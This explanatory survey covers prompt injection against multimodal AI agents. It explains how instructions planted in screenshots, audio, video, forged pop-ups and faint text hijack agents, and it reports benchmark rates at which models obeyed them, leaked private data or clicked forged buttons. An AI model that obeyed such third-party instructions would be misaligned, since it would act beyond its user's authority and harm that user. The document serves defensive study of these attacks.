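# Security of agents built on multimodal language models, including cross-modal prompt injection

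## Multimodal agents and prompt injection

A multimodal agent is a software system in which a language model takes in text, images, audio or video, plans what to do, and acts by writing code, using tools or operating a screen. Each kind of input is a modality. In a prompt injection attack, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an ordinary email or web page, to divert it from the user's task. The attack is a cross-modal prompt injection when the instructions arrive through an image, a recording or a video, or are split across several inputs, and then affect what the agent writes or does.

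The harm depends on what the hijacked system can do. In *Prompt injection*, a running series of blog posts, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) contrasts a translation app, which an attacker might get to talk like a pirate, with an assistant that can search its owner's mail and send messages. An agent that writes and runs code has much more power than that assistant.

### The agent loop

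Agents of all kinds run on the same basic cycle, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for the company's coding agent. First, the harness (the software around the model) combines the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request and any attached files into one input, with pictures and sound encoded as numbers that the model can process alongside words. The model then produces a plan and either a final answer or a request for an action, such as running a script or clicking at a point on the screen. The model cannot carry out the action itself, so the harness does it, adds the result to the input, such as an error message or a new screenshot, and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer.

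The feedback step gives an attacker more openings than a single question and answer would. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an agent's results become additional context for its next step, and that hostile content from an untrusted resource could hijack the agent at that point. An instruction that enters at the third step can still be in the input at the thirtieth unless the harness has removed it.

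An agent's harness and model are separate parts. Codex's command-line harness can run models from other companies, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). *MMSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through the illustrated instruction packages that agents load as "skills", tested the model Kimi-K3 in both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A weakness measured in one pairing of model and harness may therefore not carry over when either one changes.

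### A bug report with a recording

Suppose a developer maintains a calendar app, and a stranger reports on the project's public page that events created late in the evening show up on the wrong day. The report contains a few lines of text, a screenshot of the misplaced event, and a screen recording in which the stranger talks through the steps. The developer gives all of this to an agent and asks it to reproduce the bug, write a fix and run the tests. The agent needs the whole report because the screenshot shows the wrong date, but the stranger mentions using Auckland time only in the narration.

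| Input | Who supplied it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions in the harness | The agent's developer | Set general rules |
| Request to reproduce and fix the bug | The maintainer, who is the user | Define the task |
| The project's code and tests | The maintainer and earlier contributors | Serve as material to work on |
| Text of the bug report | A stranger | Serve as evidence about the bug |
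| Screenshot | A stranger | Serve as evidence about the bug |
| Screen recording and narration | A stranger | Serve as evidence about the bug |
| Test output and error logs | The harness, sometimes repeating a stranger's text | Serve as evidence about the fix |

When a maintainer uploads a recording that a stranger made, who made it matters more for security than who uploaded it. Logs are harder to classify, because an error message can quote text the stranger typed.

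The agent also cannot tell trusted content from untrusted content by looking for commands. The narration includes commands to open the app, add an event at half past eleven, and go back to the month view. The agent should follow these because the maintainer asked it to reproduce the bug. If the narrator then asked for something outside that task, the agent should treat the request as information about the recording and not act on it. A rule such as "ignore all instructions in attachments" would block the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from fixing the bug.

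### Injections, jailbreaks and plain mistakes

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines prompt injection as an attack by a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI, and compares it to phishing. David C gives a more technical explanation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, using the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, and the model can treat that line as an instruction even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data. Current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. They predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from everything before it, regardless of who wrote it.

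The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field such as a web form and the database executes them. NIST sees a similar flaw in both attacks because the attacker sends instructions through a channel meant for data. David C thinks the comparison misleads defenders. A database treats commands and data differently, so programmers can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the form's contents never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C doubts that they ever will. The post suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them. The maintainer's agent can change the calendar app's code and the stranger cannot, so a successful injection gives the stranger use of the agent's access. This argument is based on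 how models work and does not establish how often an attack will succeed. OpenAI and other developers do train models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones.

A jailbreak differs from prompt injection in that the user tries to make a model break its own safety rules, as the maintainer would by coaxing the agent into writing malware. The maintainer would instead be the victim of an injection if the stranger's screenshot diverted the agent while the maintainer waited for a bug fix. Usage varies, and NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection when the user overrides the developer's instructions. From here on, "prompt injection" means only the indirect kind, which a third party carries out.

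The distinction matters to anyone buying or building a filter, because a filter trained on jailbreaks learns to detect forbidden content and may well miss an injection that contains none. Willison gives the example of a planted request to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. The same request might be a normal errand if it came from the owner, and it is an attack only because of who made it. Jailbreaking and injection do overlap. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them. Jailbreaking techniques can also break defences against injection, especially those that rely on another AI model to detect it.

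An agent that misreads a blurred time in a screenshot and patches the wrong function has made an ordinary mistake, with no attacker involved. But some mistakes have the same mechanism as an injection. Willison describes a chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a gerbil, because it had retrieved software release notes containing a sample prompt that asked a model to play one. Similarly, an OpenAI employee said that one of the company's earlier audio models, when told to read aloud a question about the capital of Italy, would often say "Rome". *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), classes some failures without an adversary as unintentional prompt injection, including badly worded requests and drift over long conversations. That uses the term very broadly. The gerbil case is still relevant to security, because a system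 that follows stray instructions by accident will probably also follow ones an attacker has planted.

### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). Until then, most researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that an attacker could instead leave text where an application would later retrieve it, and demonstrated this on their own test applications, code-completion tools, and Bing's chat feature, which ran on GPT-4. Invisible text on a web page could steer Bing's sidebar. They gave worked demonstrations but no success rates. They also pointed out that models able to read images would open another route, and included one constructed example.

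In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (July 2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues altered images and audio clips so that two small open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, would either output text chosen by the attacker or follow the attacker's instruction for the rest of the conversation. The models could still answer questions about what the picture showed. The instruction persisted because the model's first reply contained it, and the chatbot fed that reply back in with each new question as part of the conversation history. This attack was not stealthy, since the user could read the reply too.

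These were proofs of concept on weak models, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues warned that some examples might not reproduce exactly. The obvious approach of adding the words to the picture or speaking them in the audio failed in their tests. They thought it might work on models trained to read text in images or to understand speech, and an agent that handles bug reports has to do both. As they also observed, a chatbot with no internet connection is still exposed, because an unsuspecting user may bring the file in, much as the maintainer does with the recording.

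### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do and is trying to achieve. Results about prompt injection are hard to interpret without one.

In NIST's terms, an injection requires "resource control", meaning the ability to change something the system will read while it runs. The attacker does not need to alter the training data or the model. In the calendar app example, the attacker controls the text, screenshot and recording in the report. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,083 attacks on agents that work with screens, documents and video, limits the attacker in much the same way. The attacker can add forged alerts, document stamps or overlays on video frames to what the agent sees, but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's instruction, the tools or the agent's permissions.

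Studies differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed white-box access, which includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). This is realistic for openly published models but much less so for commercial ones. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Studies also differ on whether the attacker knows the user's request. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes an attacker who can write into an image, video or audio file but cannot see what the user asked. Cui and colleagues let the attacker see the course of the normal task and the state of the interface when choosing where to attack. An attacker who files a bug report falls in between, because the request that follows is easy to guess.

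An attacker who can query the agent can test an attack before using it. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) assumes an attacker who can submit images of their choice and see the responses, but has no access to the model's internals. Anyone who can subscribe to the same product as the victim can do roughly the same. If the attacker doesn't know the user's request, they have to prepare the image on other requests and hope that it also works on the user's. *Erase the Injected Region*, by contrast, tests every defence on the same fixed set of attacks, without adjusting them to the defence. A good score on this test is weak evidence that a defence would stop an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and works around it.

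As for what the attacker wants, four aims cover most of the research:

- A false answer. OpenAI imagines a flat listing that gets an agent to recommend it whatever the user's criteria. The stranger might want the agent to report that the date bug lies in some other company's software.
- Leaked data. In an example from Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, text hidden in an email makes an agent forward confidential messages before it drafts the replies its user wanted. A code project may hold passwords or access keys.
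- An unauthorised action. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes manipulated images that make a model use tools such as a calendar when the user's text requested nothing of the kind. The maintainer's agent might delete files or publish a release.
- Unsafe code. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that instructions inside imported code could influence a code-completion tool. Here the agent might cure the date bug and quietly remove a security check.

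NIST adds the aim of making a system useless to its owner, for instance by setting it a long and pointless job.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack succeeds, but each study has its own definition of success.

Cui and colleagues reported two attack success rates for their tests on screens. The narrow rate counted an attack as successful if the model proposed a click inside the forged element, whether or not the click would have done any damage. The broad rate added cases where the agent accepted the false instruction or abandoned its task without hitting the target. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, the narrow rate on desktop tasks was 42.58% (89 of 209 trials) and the broad rate was 78.95% (165 of the same 209). Some of the difference may reflect poor aim, because an agent that decides to obey a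 forged alert but clicks beside the button counts as safe under the narrow definition.

Other papers define a successful attack differently. *Erase the Injected Region* counts partial compliance with the planted instruction as a success. *Repeat-After-Me* requires the agent to carry out a separate task of the attacker's. *MMSkillRisk* requires the agent to submit a dangerous operation that its user never authorised, and also reports how often the agent does this and finishes the legitimate job. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of agent harnesses, also scores the user's task separately from the attack, so one run can succeed at both. Those runs ought to worry the maintainer most, because the date bug is gone and nothing in the finished fix gives a reason to look further.

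The number of trials also matters when interpreting results. *HarnessRisk* runs each of its 128 cases three times, for 384 trials per pairing of model and harness, while Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. An agent can look safe when measured by the attack success rate per attempt but poor when measured by the rate per target under repeated attack.

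## How images, sound and video enter the model

The language model inside a multimodal agent processes a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers, so other components must first turn the calendar app's screenshot and recording into vectors of the same kind as those for the maintainer's words. The makers of the leading commercial models publish little about how they do this, so the clearest descriptions come from technical reports on open models.

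### From a screenshot to visual tokens

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each one, called an embedding, in a fixed table. Pixels have no such table, so an image needs two further components, a vision encoder and an adapter. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba, describes a typical arrangement. The vision encoder, a separate neural network, computes features for each small patch of the image. The adapter then compresses every two-by-two block of features into one vector of the length the language model expects. The language model processes these vectors, called visual tokens, together with the text around them. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the language model's first three layers, so some visual detail reaches the language model by a second path.

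The adapter has to learn this translation. The Qwen team first trained only the adapter, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures, visual knowledge and images containing text, then trained all the parts together. The training data also included some 30 million real images containing text and about as many synthetic ones in other languages. An agent needs to read text in images to find the wrong date in the stranger's screenshot, but this ability also lets it read a command there.

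### Three schemes for sound

Early voice systems used a pipeline in which one program transcribed the speech, a text-only model wrote an answer, and another program read it aloud. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that transcription discards acoustic information and each step adds delay. Newer end-to-end models process the audio directly, using one of three schemes.

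In the discrete-token scheme, an audio tokeniser extracts acoustic features and replaces them with entries from a fixed codebook. The developer adds these entries to the language model's vocabulary, so speech becomes a sequence of tokens, like text. In the continuous-feature scheme, an adapter projects the acoustic features directly into the text embedding space without using a codebook, as it would for an image. Continuous features keep more acoustic detail than codebook entries but are less compact. The hybrid scheme supplies both, and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that takes them as separate input streams.

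The codebook apparently does little to block tampering, even though it rounds away small changes. Chen and colleagues hijacked all 13 models they tested, which had diverse architectures.

A pipeline has one security advantage, because it leaves a transcript that a person or a filter can check before the agent acts. But if the narrator in the bug report asks for something improper, the request reaches the language model as ordinary text, which may be what models obey most readily. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six models two harmless but contradictory instructions, one typed and one inside an image. All six favoured the typed one, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 for Kimi-K2.6. Given only one instruction, the models nearly always followed it, whether it was text or an image. The preference for text may therefore give the maintainer little protection, because their request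 to fix the date bug does not contradict an extra instruction in the screenshot.

### Video as stills and sound

Most models receive a video as a series of still images. The model in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) encodes each sampled frame as an independent picture and puts a written timestamp in front of it. If the model also takes the soundtrack, the two streams must stay synchronized. *OmniSIFT* (2026), for example, describes grouping the visual and audio tokens into two-second chunks and interleaving them with the text instructions. Some designs process the different media with more shared components. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) passes images, audio and video through the same central encoder, with separate components only at its input and output.

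Developers do add labels to this stream. In the *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026), special tokens mark where each visual or audio segment begins and ends. These tokens identify the type of input, but not who supplied it. If the maintainer dictated the request, the maintainer's voice and the stranger's narration would both get the audio marker.

### One sequence for every source

Once everything is encoded, the model's output depends on a single joined sequence:

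$$p(y \mid x)=\prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\,y_{<t}), \qquad x=[\,s,\;u,\;E_{\text{img}}(v),\;E_{\text{aud}}(a)\,]$$

*s* stands for the system instructions, *u* for the maintainer's request, *v* for the screenshot and video frames, and *a* for the narration. Each *E* is an encoder with its adapter, and θ is the model's learned weights. The model generates the output *y*, which may be an answer or a request to run a command, one token at a time. The stranger's narration is on the same side of the bar as the system instructions. The structure of the expression neither gives *s* priority over *a* nor restricts *a* to supplying facts, so any such rule must be learned in training, through θ.

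The same holds inside the network. Language models combine information from different positions in the sequence through a mechanism called attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this step into a trusted part and an untrusted part. In simplified form, the vector at a position *c* where the model settles on an action is:

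$$h_c=\sum_{j\in \text{trusted}}\alpha_{cj}\,W h_j\;+\sum_{j\in \text{untrusted}}\alpha_{cj}\,W h_j$$

Each *h<sub>j</sub>* is the vector at another position, α is the attention that position receives, and *W* is a matrix of learned weights. Both sums use the same *W* and are added together. Training can reduce the attention given to a stranger's material, but not usefully to zero, because the calendar agent needs the narration to reproduce the bug.

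### Learned priority among sources

Harnesses also label each message with a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to rank instructions by role. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. It usually has fewer than five levels of privilege, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026).

OpenAI (2025) sets out its intended ranking of instructions in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's own rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Tool outputs, quoted text, file attachments and multimodal data have no authority by default, even inside a user's message, though the user can delegate some to them. Under this rule, the stranger's screenshot counts as information rather than instructions, even though the maintainer uploaded it. Where nobody has marked the untrusted text in a message,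 the model should make a "best effort" to infer where it begins and ends.

The rule is harder to apply to sound. Chen and colleagues point out that the audio in voice chat may contain the user's instruction, material to analyse, or both. If the maintainer talks to the agent while the recording plays in the background, one stream carries both the maintainer's voice and the recorded speaker's, although only the maintainer is allowed to give the agent orders.

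Training makes a model more likely to respect the ranking but cannot guarantee it, because training rewards correct behaviour on examples, and several internal rules can produce that behaviour. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a reliable rule exists for text. Chat systems separate messages with reserved tokens that a message's own text cannot contain, so a model only has to find the latest reserved token and read the role next to it. A transformer (the standard design for language models) could do this with two layers. Yet every model they tested also relied on weaker cues, such as whether a passage sounds like a user or is formatted like a new message. In ordinary conversations all of these rules give the same answer, so ordinary training does not reward the reliable one over the others.

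In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found a similar weakness inside the models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. In one test on the open model gpt-oss-20b, they relabelled passages of the model's own reasoning as user text. The probes still gave an average probability of 85% that these passages were the model's reasoning, the same as with the correct labels, so the style of the passages had more influence than the label on the role the model assigned.

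Edelman and colleagues placed text that impersonated the user in the results of an agent's tools. They compared how often models carried out the attacker's tasks with how often they did the same tasks for the real user. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, complied with the impersonator in 29.7% of cases and with the user in 28.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished between them somewhat, complying with the impersonator in 22.0% of cases and with the user in 34.8%. The test favoured the attacker because nothing filtered the planted text, but it suggests that some recent models can barely tell a good impersonation from the real user.

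In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) used only text examples to train vision-language models to rank instructions, and found that the training carried over only partly to images. It worked less well when the model had to combine a picture with accompanying text to understand an instruction. The conflicts they tested were between the system's rules and the user's request, which is closer to a jailbreak than to instructions in a third party's screenshot, so the result is only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

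Even perfect role tracking would depend on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes harnesses that present outside content to the model with more authority than that content should have.

### What people and models perceive differently

The model receives something different from what a maintainer sees when watching the recording. Watching the whole recording before passing it to the agent is still worth doing.

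Encoders can handle only a limited number of pixels and tokens, so harnesses shrink large inputs. In the setup *TimeLens* (2025) used with Qwen2.5-VL, each frame of a 110-second video had at most about 320 by 320 pixels. A full-HD screen has around twenty times as many, so small calendar labels may well become unreadable when it is shrunk to that size. Shrinking also blends neighbouring pixels, so the smaller copy can contain patterns that nobody would notice in the original. A person may also overlook pale grey lettering on a white background, but the encoder works from pixel values and may pick up the difference if it survives resizing and compression.

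Models also receive only a fraction of a video's frames. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, gave GPT-5 one frame per second, Qwen3-VL two per second, and InternVL3.5 32 frames in total, whatever the video's length. For a ten-minute recording, 32 frames is about one every 19 seconds, so a warning that stays on screen for five seconds could be missed. An image shown too briefly for a viewer to read may also be sampled, and the model then receives it like any other still picture. These settings were chosen for the benchmark, and a commercial agent may sample differently.

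People tend to follow one speaker and tune out other sounds, but an audio encoder converts the whole mixture, including a quiet voice under the narration or a distortion that listeners would take for an echo.

Models may also weigh poor evidence differently from people. A statistically ideal observer gives a blurry picture less weight than a sharp one but still uses it. The six vision-language models in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tended to ignore a coarse image altogether. If resizing blurs the screenshot and the text of the bug report gives a different date, the agent might rely on the text alone.

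### Whether the weakness is inherent

Pant and colleagues try to turn David C's view, that models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, into a theorem. Suppose an observer sees one vector inside the model and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is:

$$P_e^{\star}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\text{TV}\right)$$

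TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of vectors are, from 0 when their distributions are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. At 0.98, the best method of guessing which group a vector came from is still wrong 1% of the time. The word "delete" has the same embedding whether the maintainer or the stranger wrote it, so the two groups overlap as they enter the model. The paper adds that untrusted material feeds into the same sums that decide the model's actions, and that no finite amount of training can cover every way of encoding the same content. It concludes that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that harmless changes of form will never alter a decision such as whether to use a tool.

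Pant and colleagues prove the overlap only for the raw embeddings. Deeper in the network, where the vectors also reflect position and role labels, they assume it. They dismiss delimiters as forgeable, which is true of ordinary punctuation but does not seem to hold for the reserved tokens that Edelman and colleagues describe. The property that Pant and colleagues study is also not quite resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every command in every screenshot, however the attacker encoded it, would satisfy the definition without being secure.

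Trained resistance has improved a great deal while the basic design has stayed the same, so the architecture alone does not determine how often attacks succeed. In 2023, invisible text on a web page could steer Bing's chat feature. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injection in a web page, it succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against the 2025 models they tested, apart from gpt-oss-20b at 26%. Sansoterra and colleagues made existing models more robust to image attacks through training alone.

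But when Ye and colleagues added text imitating the model's own reasoning to the injections, the success rate against the same models rose to 56–70%. The models had learned to resist a familiar attack without learning to track where text came from. The claim of an inherent weakness is therefore only partly right. Training can make breaches rare, but it can't rule them out because the standard design enforces no boundary.

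The lack of a boundary between instructions and data is a feature of the standard design, not of all language models. Pant and colleagues exempt systems that process trusted and untrusted input separately or leave decisions about tools to outside software, and *ASIDE* (2025) gives instructions and data different embeddings from the start. ASIDE requires tokens to be labelled as instructions or data, so something outside the model would still need to note that the maintainer uploaded the recording but a stranger made it.

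## Instructions in images and on screens

Visual prompt injection reaches an agent through an image or a rendered screen. In the calendar app example, it could arrive in the stranger's screenshot or on any web page the agent opens while investigating the date bug. Sorting these attacks by what a person would see helps, because looking at the screenshot gives the maintainer a decent defence against some of them and none against others.

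| Class | What a person would see | Access the attacker needs | How it acts on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text in a picture | Readable words that don't belong there | The ability to supply an image; being able to query the model helps a great deal | The model reads the words and treats them as an instruction |
| Forged dialogs and pop-ups | An apparent system alert, sign-in request or advertisement | Control of part of a page or screen, such as an advertising slot | The model takes the forgery for part of the interface and clicks or obeys it |
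| Faint or tiny text | Little or nothing | The ability to supply a page or image, and for some attacks a good guess at how the system resizes images | The same as plain text, but out of the user's sight |
| Optimised pixel changes | An ordinary picture, perhaps with slight noise | In most successful tests, the target model's weights | The altered pixels push the model towards an output the attacker chose |

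Many of the studies below date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested. The results show which attacks can work and under what conditions, but not how often they succeed against agents in use in December 2026.

### Plain text in a picture

Writing an instruction into an image failed on the small open models of 2023. Newer models read text in images well, but they often don't follow instructions written there. *Repeat-After-Me* tested this on three commercial models from 2026. In each of 100 trials, the model received a document image, an ordinary question about it, and a tool it was instructed to use only if the user's request explicitly required it. An attack succeeded only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right arguments. Instructions written as ordinary sentences in the image succeeded in 0% of trials on Claude Opus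 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One possible explanation is that a model with a typed question to answer treats words in an image as part of the document. This fits with *Render Before Reading*, which found a preference for typed instructions when they contradicted instructions in an image.

The protection was much weaker against a more persistent attacker. When another AI model repeatedly revised the planted text based on the target's responses, the success rates rose to 47% on Claude Opus 4.7, 47% on GPT-5.5 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without this feedback, the same style of attack succeeded only 6% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A developer who tested those two models with a fixed set of planted instructions would have concluded that they were fairly safe.

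Getting a model to leak information was easier than getting it to make a tool call. In a second test, the system prompt contained an invented user's personal details and an instruction not to reveal them. The refined images extracted the detail the attacker wanted in 90% of trials on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% on the other two models. Instructions in ordinary sentences never worked on any of the three.

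The highest rates are for an attacker who can query the victim's model and knows the user's question. Images prepared on Claude Opus 4.7 worked less often on other models: 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text prepared for one picture and question, then moved to another, succeeded in 30% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stranger could probably expect something closer to these lower rates, although a request to fix a reported bug is easier to predict than most.

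The planted text was one short, visible line, so a maintainer who looked at the screenshot would have a fair chance of spotting it. Such a check does little to protect against images the agent finds itself while browsing.

### Forged dialogs and pop-ups

A forged dialog exploits an agent's need to respond to real ones. An agent that never dismissed a cookie notice or confirmed a download would be of little use.

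Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added pop-ups to the screens in two standard test suites, one of desktop tasks and one of web tasks. Agents running on GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked the pop-up in an average of 86% of the steps where one appeared. Experienced users would usually recognise and ignore such pop-ups.

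That figure assumes that the attacker knew the user's request and tailored the pop-up to it. When the attacker instead used software to infer the request from the screen, GPT-4-Turbo's click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% on desktop tasks with plain screenshots, and GPT-4o's fell from 62.1% to 8.0% on web tasks. The test harness also discarded the clicks and let the agent carry on, so the study measured how readily agents clicked, not what an attacker could have gained.

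*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases set on working imitations of five platforms. Malicious instructions appeared in pop-ups on the imitation Amazon, Booking.com and BBC sites, in chat messages on Messenger, and in emails. They typically told the agent to upload or delete a private file, and the test environment contained such files so the attacks could succeed. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it.

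The study compared computer-use agents, which see screenshots and act by clicking and typing, with browser-use agents, which also get a web page's underlying elements. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model it tested as both kinds of agent.

| Platform | Attacks completed, Sonnet 3.7 as computer-use agent | Attacks completed, Sonnet 3.7 as browser-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100.0% |
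| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

On the three sites with pop-ups, the browser-use agent did far worse. The other five browser-use models, including GPT-5, also attempted the attacker's task in at least 94.7% of cases on these sites. A browser-use agent receives the planted instruction both in the screenshot and as text in the page's code, and the text may well influence it more.

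But this comparison doesn't show that giving an agent the page's elements makes it unsafe in general, because the two agents were tested under different conditions. The computer-use agent ran in Anthropic's own framework, which had extra defences against prompt injection, while the browser-use framework had none. Only computer-use agents were tested on the 71.6% of the benchmark that required access to the computer's files or programs. The gap also disappeared on email and reversed on Messenger, though Messenger accounted for only 7.5% of the cases.

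Newer models were sometimes less safe. As a computer-use agent on the Amazon site, Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 4.4% of attacks, while its successor, Sonnet 3.7, completed 31.7%. On Booking.com, Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack and declined to act in 64.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for Sonnet 3.7.

The user's task also made a big difference. On the email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user wanted it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user wanted a summary. Cao and colleagues suggest that an instruction to send something seems more plausible to an agent that is already composing messages. If they are right, the maintainer's agent is particularly vulnerable, because it already edits files and runs commands, so an injected instruction to do either would seem plausible.

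All of these attacks displayed the malicious task openly on the screen. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead gave pop-ups harmless wording and hid where their buttons led.

### Forged alerts across five domains

Cui and colleagues published MMA-SafetyBench, the broadest of these tests, in October 2026. It contains 1,083 trajectories, which are recorded sequences of screens and actions from ordinary tasks. At a chosen point in each trajectory, the researchers replaced or altered what the agent would see. They inserted forged security checks, crash warnings and permission requests on web pages, desktops and phones. They added official-looking stamps and directives to documents, and placed a forged alert in the last frame the agent retrieved from a video.

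They ran the same attacks on nine models. Four were proprietary: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and SEED-1.8. The other five had open weights: GLM-4.6V, Kimi-K2.5, InternVL3-38B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision. The table gives averages over all nine, some of which were calculated from the results for individual models.

| Domain | Trajectories | Attack success rate | Rate including disrupted tasks | Attack success rate, neutral prompt | Attack success rate, safety prompt |
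|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 200 | 43.00% | 59.56% | 37.72% | 12.50% |
| Documents | 200 | 48.89% | 57.67% | 45.28% | 14.11% |
| Desktop | 209 | 63.69% | 85.86% | 59.17% | 30.09% |
| Mobile | 283 | 51.24% | 70.12% | 46.49% | 15.08% |
| Video | 191 | 69.17% | 73.18% | 64.34% | 25.94% |
| Mean of the five domains | | 55.20% | 69.28% | 50.60% | 19.54% |

On web, desktop and mobile tasks, an attack succeeded if the model predicted a click inside the forged element. The test did not carry out the click, so choosing a forged "reset" button did not reset a device, and the test could not show whether a confirmation step or a lack of permissions would have prevented the damage. On document and video tasks, an attack succeeded if the model produced the output the attacker wanted, such as a false label on a job applicant's record. This is closer to real harm because another program might use the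 output directly.

The averages hide large differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro had an attack success rate of 21.00% on documents and 73.68% on desktops. Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, with 58.00% on documents and 42.58% on desktops. A model chosen for its low attack success rate on documents could therefore be a poor choice for desktop work. The desktop and video averages also cover less variety than the number of trajectories suggests, because the 209 desktop trajectories came from 42 distinct tasks and the video tasks came from 13 videos.

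#### Counting disrupted tasks

The wider of Cui and colleagues' two measures, the semantic compromise rate, also counts attacks that derailed the agent without producing the target output. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktops, the two measures were 42.58% and 78.95%, the largest gap for any model in any domain. In one desktop case, the user wanted to open a database of natural products and a forged window requested authorisation. The model said it would click the button to authorise access but then predicted a point outside it, so only the wider measure counted the attack.

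The wider measure also has a problem, because it counts agents that gave up, got stuck in a loop or produced output in the wrong format along with those that accepted the false instruction. An agent that stops work when a suspicious alert appears has failed its user, but it hasn't helped the attacker much unless the attacker only wanted to stop the work. The true rate at which agents accepted the instruction presumably lies between the two measures.

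GPT-5 assigned the scores, even though it was one of the models under test. It agreed with human reviewers on 290 of 300 sampled trajectories, and most of the disagreements were about whether a model had refused or partly complied. An agent that never reacted to the forged alert counted as safe, even if it had not recognised a threat.

#### How much the prompts mattered

The standard prompts in this benchmark made the agents easier to fool. The desktop prompt included an instruction to "trust on-screen prompts as necessary system steps", and the document prompt included a requirement to comply with administrative notices in the paperwork. A sceptic could fairly argue that the agents were only following these instructions.

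Cui and colleagues therefore repeated the test with neutral prompts, which removed the encouragement to trust alerts and told the agent not to give on-screen messages priority over the user's request. The mean attack success rate fell only from 55.20% to 50.60%. Such a small drop, even with this mild warning added, is fairly strong evidence that the original prompts were not the main reason the attacks succeeded. The agents were also competent at the tasks themselves, completing 84.03% on average when there was no attack.

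The neutral prompts lowered the attack success rate in 40 of the 45 combinations of model and domain and raised it in the other five. For Llama 3.2 11B Vision on desktops, the rate rose from 14.35% to 35.89%.

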